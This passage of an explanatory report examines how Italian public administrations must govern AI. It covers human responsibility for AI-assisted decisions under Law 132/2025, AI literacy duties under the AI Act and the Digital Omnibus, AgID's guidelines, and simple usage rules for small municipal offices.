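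The Senate approved the bill on 20 March 2025, by 85 votes to 42. LeggeZero's *Cosa prevede il disegno di legge sull'IA approvato dal Senato* (2025) called it not particularly revolutionary and concentrated on the Senate's changes. It did not discuss the rule on human decisions in administrations, so it does not show Belisario's view of that rule. The newsletter did point out a possible contradiction between the ban on obligations beyond those of the AI Act, now Article 3(5), and the powers the bill gave the government to write further rules. Article 14 raises a similar question, since it imposes duties on offices whose systems are not high-risk. The best answer is probably that Article 14 regulates how administrations decide and leaves the requirements for AI systems to the Act.

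The newsletter's objection about money matters more for oversight. It asked how administrations could manage the change without dedicated resources, and the final text of Article 14 still requires them to comply using their existing staff and funds. In the rent subsidy example, reading 1,100 files for ten minutes each would take one official about 183 hours, or five weeks. A municipality that cannot spare the time could check the households just above and below the cutoff, plus a random sample from the rest of the list.

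### Whether naming a responsible person is enough

Naming an official gives that person a reason to look at the file and gives a rejected applicant someone to question. The word "solely" also removes the excuse that the computer decided.

But responsibility can also push an official towards accepting the AI's recommendation. If an official moves a family down the list and it loses its home, the record will show who made the change, whereas an error in a ranking the official left alone will look like the system's, regardless of Article 14. The responsible official may also be unable to correct the cause of an error, such as poor training data that only the supplier can see. Article 14 does not relieve the supplier of its own duties, because the law must be interpreted consistently with the AI Act.

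It makes sense to penalise the organisation, because it controls the workload and the approval screen. Article 14 contains no penalty of its own, but under the government's draft decree the municipality, as deployer, would face fines for breaches of Article 26. This would give it a reason to provide the time and support its official needs.

A municipality also needs to find out whether its checks work. It could add a few test files with known errors before each review and count how many the official catches. The share of recommendations that staff accept is not enough, because a 98% acceptance rate could mean that the system is accurate or that officials are inattentive. Neither the Act nor Law 132/2025 expressly requires such a test, but it would cost little. For the rent subsidy, a good test file would be that of a recent arrival whom the system has ranked too low.

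## Civil servants who use chatbots: AI literacy and the AgID guidelines

Employees often start using chatbots without their office having decided to adopt them, whereas a municipality has to decide to buy a system that ranks rent applicants. In February 2025 the newsletter LeggeZero observed that public employees were using AI tools, often with no instructions or internal rules and sometimes through their personal accounts. It gave no figures, so this is the impression of lawyers who advise public bodies.

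### How many civil servants use AI

A survey published sixteen months later supports that impression. FPA, a company that runs conferences and research on the Italian public sector, found that 66% of public employees use AI and that innovation often still depends on individual initiative (Aliperto, 2026, *PA digitale, il 66% dei dipendenti usa l'AI*).

The figure may be too high for the public sector as a whole. For an earlier survey, between December 2025 and January 2026, FPA (2026) recruited 500 public employees and other people working in the sector through its own community. People who follow an organisation devoted to innovation are probably keener on AI than the average public employee. If FPA recruited respondents for the later survey in the same way, the true share is likely to be lower.

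"Uses AI" also covers everyone from someone who translates one email a month to someone who drafts every decision with a chatbot. The percentage doesn't show how many people use personal accounts or enter residents' data. But even if the true share were half as large, a municipality with 60 employees would have about 20 users and would need rules for them.

### A letter drafted on a personal account

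Suppose a woman writes to a small town's social services office to ask for more hours of home care. A clerk pastes her letter, including her name and diagnosis, into a chatbot on a personal account. The clerk changes a few words in the chatbot's draft reply and sends it.

Drafting a letter does not make the chatbot a high-risk system, so the heaviest duties in the AI Act would not apply even after December 2027. But the town has let health data go to a company with which it has no data-handling contract, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR. Law 132/2025 also requires administrations to keep their use of AI traceable, and the only record of this use is in the clerk's own account, where the office can't retrieve it. And if the chatbot has made up a regional rule that caps home care at six hours a week, the woman may give up hours she is entitled to.

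The town may not count as a deployer here. The Act's definition covers a body that uses a system "under its authority", and a town that had forbidden chatbots could argue that the clerk acted outside that authority. The argument is weak if managers know that staff use chatbots and accept the drafts. Even if it succeeded, the town would still have a privacy problem, because it has to protect the data it holds from careless employees too.

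Banning chatbots is the easiest response but probably a poor one, because staff who find them useful can keep using them on their phones. As an alternative, LeggeZero describes Pair, an AI platform that Singapore's government provides to its civil servants. It saves them an estimated 46% of their time on the most routine tasks. The newsletter also mentions ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for American government agencies with additional security and confidentiality guarantees.

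An official account with a proper contract would solve much of the data problem and let the office keep records, but it would not stop the clerk from believing the invented rule. LeggeZero similarly warns that administrations can't simply buy licences and hand them out to employees.

### Article 4 before and after the Digital Omnibus

Article 4 of the Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on their behalf. The article has applied since 2 February 2025, whatever the system's risk class, so a town hall whose only AI is a chatbot has this duty. LeggeZero's March 2024 guide does not discuss Article 4.

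The European Commission explained the original wording in a set of questions and answers, *Alfabetizzazione AI*. "Anyone else" includes contractors and service providers, so a town that pays an outside firm to write its newsletter with AI has to consider that firm's skills too. The Commission also said that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate must comply, and that the employees should know about specific risks. These include hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, which the clerk in the example needed to be warned about.

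The Commission asked for little paperwork. Employers do not have to measure what their staff know, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer, and an internal record of training and other guidance is enough. But it set out a minimum for the content. An organisation should:

- give its people a general understanding of what AI is, how it works and which systems the organisation uses;
- consider whether it develops AI or only uses other people's systems;
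- consider the risks of those systems and what staff need to know about them;
- design its training around the answers, taking account of what staff already know and of the people whom the systems affect.

In many cases, according to the Commission, asking staff to read the instructions for use would not be enough.

The Digital Omnibus then replaced the article. Under the new wording, providers and deployers must take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy for any person. The article still covers the same people and lists the same factors to consider, including staff members' knowledge, experience and training, the context of use, and the people on whom the organisation will use the system. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European board of national AI authorities must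 adopt recommendations with common objectives.

The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that strict duties to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and burdened smaller businesses in particular. They still call AI literacy a strategic priority, regardless of legal duties and penalties.

The change is smaller than it first appears, because the old duty was already one of best efforts and the Commission had already ruled out tests of knowledge. The new wording removes the argument that an office broke the law because its staff still knew too little after training. An authority can now only ask what the office did and whether it suited the people concerned. A single generic video for the mayor's press officer, the social workers and the IT technician would still be hard to defend, because it ignores the differences that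 Article 4 requires employers to consider.

National authorities had no chance to enforce the original version, because the amendment took effect six days before 2 August 2026, when the Commission had said they would start supervising the duty. Article 4 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million, so any penalty depends on national law. The Commission thought a penalty more likely where a lack of training had led to an incident, such as a wrongly refused service.

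Italian public bodies also have training duties that the Omnibus did not change. The training measures in Article 14 of Law 132/2025 are already compulsory, including for staff who use chatbots. From December 2027, people who oversee high-risk systems will also need specific training under Article 26 of the AI Act. An administration that cancelled its courses because of the Omnibus would be making a mistake.

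### What AgID's guidelines require

AgID published its draft guidelines on adopting AI in the same month that Article 4 began to apply. According to LeggeZero, they cover ministries, regions, municipalities and schools, as well as companies under public control and operators of public services, for their activities in the public interest. A water company that answers customers with a chatbot could therefore be covered.

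According to the newsletter, AgID's *Bozza di linee guida per l'adozione di IA nella pubblica amministrazione* (2025) combines mandatory rules with recommendations. The draft separates them with a convention from technical standards. "DEVE" (must) marks a requirement, "DOVREBBE" (should) means that a body may choose another approach after understanding and carefully weighing the implications, and "PUÒ" (may) leaves the choice open. A small office short of time can start by searching the document for "DEVE", "DEVONO" and the matching prohibitions.

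AgID issues the guidelines under Article 71 of the digital administration code, Italy's main law on digital government. The Council of State treated guidelines of this kind as binding in a 2017 opinion.

LeggeZero reports that the draft requires administrations to develop the skills to govern AI and to invest in their employees' AI literacy. It distinguishes literacy from awareness, which means knowing that AI exists and affects daily work. Literacy includes understanding how and why it does. A clerk who has heard that chatbots make mistakes is aware, but one who understands that a chatbot can produce a convincing reference to a regulation that doesn't exist, and so looks the regulation up, has some literacy.

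This goes further than Article 4, which no longer calls for any particular level of literacy. The Act also separates literacy from awareness less sharply, because its definition of literacy includes awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. AgID's distinction is more useful to an office planning a course because it rules out sessions such as an expert's hour-long talk on the future of work with no practice using a chatbot.

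The guidelines stayed in draft for almost 21 months. AgID issued the final version with Determination 169 of 9 November 2026 (Maci, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA, ecco le linee guida AgID*). This version covers risk classification, governance, data quality, cybersecurity and staff training. La Tecnica della Scuola's *Intelligenza artificiale nelle PA. Pubblicate le Linee guida AgID* confirms that it still applies to schools.

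Cinzia Sapia, who heads the IT company Minsait's public-sector business in Italy, summarised the main organisational demands in *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA* (2026). Each body must have an AI strategy consistent with its PIAO, the plan in which Italian administrations set out their objectives and staffing. The digital transition officer coordinates the strategy. The method is a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, based on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in organisations. Sapia's company sells services to administrations, which may explain why she also stresses the role of technology partners.

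The link to the PIAO will work less well for bodies with fewer than 50 employees, which prepare only a simplified plan. Schools prepare no plan at all, so a head teacher will have to put the strategy elsewhere.

Two companion sets of guidelines deal with developing and buying AI. LeggeZero expected them within months of February 2025, but AgID's press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the consultation period for the drafts as 12 March to 11 April 2026. After a consultation, AgID must also hear the administrations concerned and the data protection authority, and obtain the opinion of the joint conference of the state, regions and local authorities, before it can adopt guidelines. A body preparing a tender should check whether AgID has adopted these guidelines before treating them as binding.

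AgID's *Bozza di Linee Guida per lo sviluppo di sistemi di Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) will matter mainly to bodies that build or commission AI systems. Most small offices will need the purchasing draft more. That draft, *Bozza di linee guida per il procurement di IA* (2026), applies to every component of an application or infrastructure that uses AI, including AI built into a larger product. A town that renews its word-processing licences and receives a writing assistant with them may therefore be buying AI without intending to.

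### The paradox and the lack of governance

LeggeZero's main criticism concerns length and complexity. The February 2025 draft was 119 pages long with its annexes, and the British government's AI playbook, published in the same week, was 118. LeggeZero saw a paradox for smaller bodies, since a tool meant to simplify their work comes with rules they may be unable to manage.

The page count somewhat overstates the burden. More than a third of the draft consists of annexes, and some of these, such as an eight-page model code of ethics, could save offices work. LeggeZero points out that part of the text restates existing law, especially the AI Act. But a municipal secretary with no legal department still has to read the draft to find out which parts are new. About 70% of Italian municipalities have fewer than 5,000 residents, and in many of them the person who reads the guidelines will also run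 the elections and sign the contracts.

The working group for AgID's draft included local government, through the association of Italian municipalities and the union of provinces, as well as ministries and large bodies such as the pensions institute. The guidelines also address the criticism by requiring measures to be proportionate to the context of use and the system's objectives, a principle to which the legal scholars Marchetti and Rangone draw attention. This helps a town that uses a chatbot only to tidy up its prose, but the town must still judge what is proportionate, which takes some of the expertise it lacks.

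Help from larger bodies would be a better answer. Tambato (2025), an AgID director, proposes in the presentation *Le Linee Guida sull'IA e la gestione dei dati* that higher-level administrations act as intermediaries for local ones. They would map the needs and readiness of the bodies in their area, suggest strategies and, where appropriate, do the work themselves. If a province wrote one set of rules and one course for 40 small towns, the length of the guidelines would matter much less. But Law 132/2025 provides no money, and provinces have other work to do.

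Other observers complain that administrations have too little governance of AI. Aliperto put the need for a governance model in the headline of the report on FPA's survey, and Sapia describes the challenge as moving from experiments to governance. Their call for more organisation seems at first to contradict LeggeZero, where the concern is too many rules.

The two complaints are compatible as descriptions of the problem. A town can have a 119-page document on its server and still have a clerk who pastes diagnoses into a personal chatbot account. The document's length may even contribute to the lack of governance, if officials put off a task that looks too big to start. LeggeZero was one of the first to complain about missing instructions, in the same issue as its remarks on the paradox, and it never argued that administrations should do without rules.

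The main disagreement is about what to do next. People who think governance is missing will want every public body to have a strategy, named roles and indicators, which is roughly what AgID now requires, while those who worry about the burden will want a few rules that a busy employee can follow. AgID's approach makes sense for a region or a large city, which may run dozens of systems. In a town with twelve employees and one chatbot, a management cycle based on an international standard is likely to produce documents that nobody uses. The town should still write the strategy, since the guidelines require one, but it could keep it to a page and spend its time on rules for staff.

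### What a small office can do

Some bodies set their own AI rules without waiting for AgID's final text. Italy's transport regulator, the Autorità di Regolazione dei Trasporti (2025), adopted an internal regulation on AI in October 2025, the month Law 132/2025 took effect. The regulation cites Article 14 of that law as well as the AI Act. Both are a sensible basis for any office's rules, because Article 14 already applies to ordinary chatbots.

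The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so an office that borrows from the regulation should adjust the passage where the regulator says the Act requires transparency, human supervision and risk reduction for systems of "limited or high" risk. For a chatbot that helps to prepare a decision, the rule that a person remains responsible comes from Law 132/2025.

Smaller bodies have issued guidelines too. Montespertoli, a Tuscan town of about 13,000 people, presented its own in October 2026, a month before AgID's final version. Nove da Firenze's *L'AI nella Pubblica Amministrazione, come utilizzarla?* quotes Pierini, the town councillor responsible, as saying the aim is to govern AI instead of being subjected to it.

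An office with very little time could begin with a single page. These five rules would have prevented most of what went wrong with the home care letter, and the last guards against a more serious mistake:

- Staff use only approved tools, through accounts in the office's name.
- Nobody enters personal data unless the office has checked that the contract with the supplier allows it.
- Whoever signs a document checks every law, date and figure in it against the original source.
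- The file records which tool helped to prepare a decision.
- Nobody uses a chatbot to score, rank or select people without asking the digital transition officer.

An employee who broke the last rule could make the town the provider of a high-risk system, and a manager might not find out for months.

The digital transition officer is the natural choice to look after this page. Every Italian administration must already have one, and the digital administration code lets local bodies share the function, which suits small towns. LeggeZero (2025) gave particular attention to these officers' changing role in its autumn course for public bodies, which covered technology, law and organisation in six sessions totalling 24 hours. The newsletter named the course after the "Chief AI Officer", but a small town does not need to create that post, because the Commission requires no special structure for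 Article 4 and AgID's guidelines give the coordinating role to the digital transition officer.

In a town with twelve employees, a two-hour session for everyone would take 24 hours of staff time, the same as sending one officer on that course. If the town can manage only one this year, it should probably choose the session, since Article 4 concerns everyone who uses the tools. The officer could bring three real letters with the names removed, ask the group to draft replies with the approved chatbot, and have them look up every rule cited in the drafts. Afterwards the officer would note the date, participants and topics for the town's internal record.
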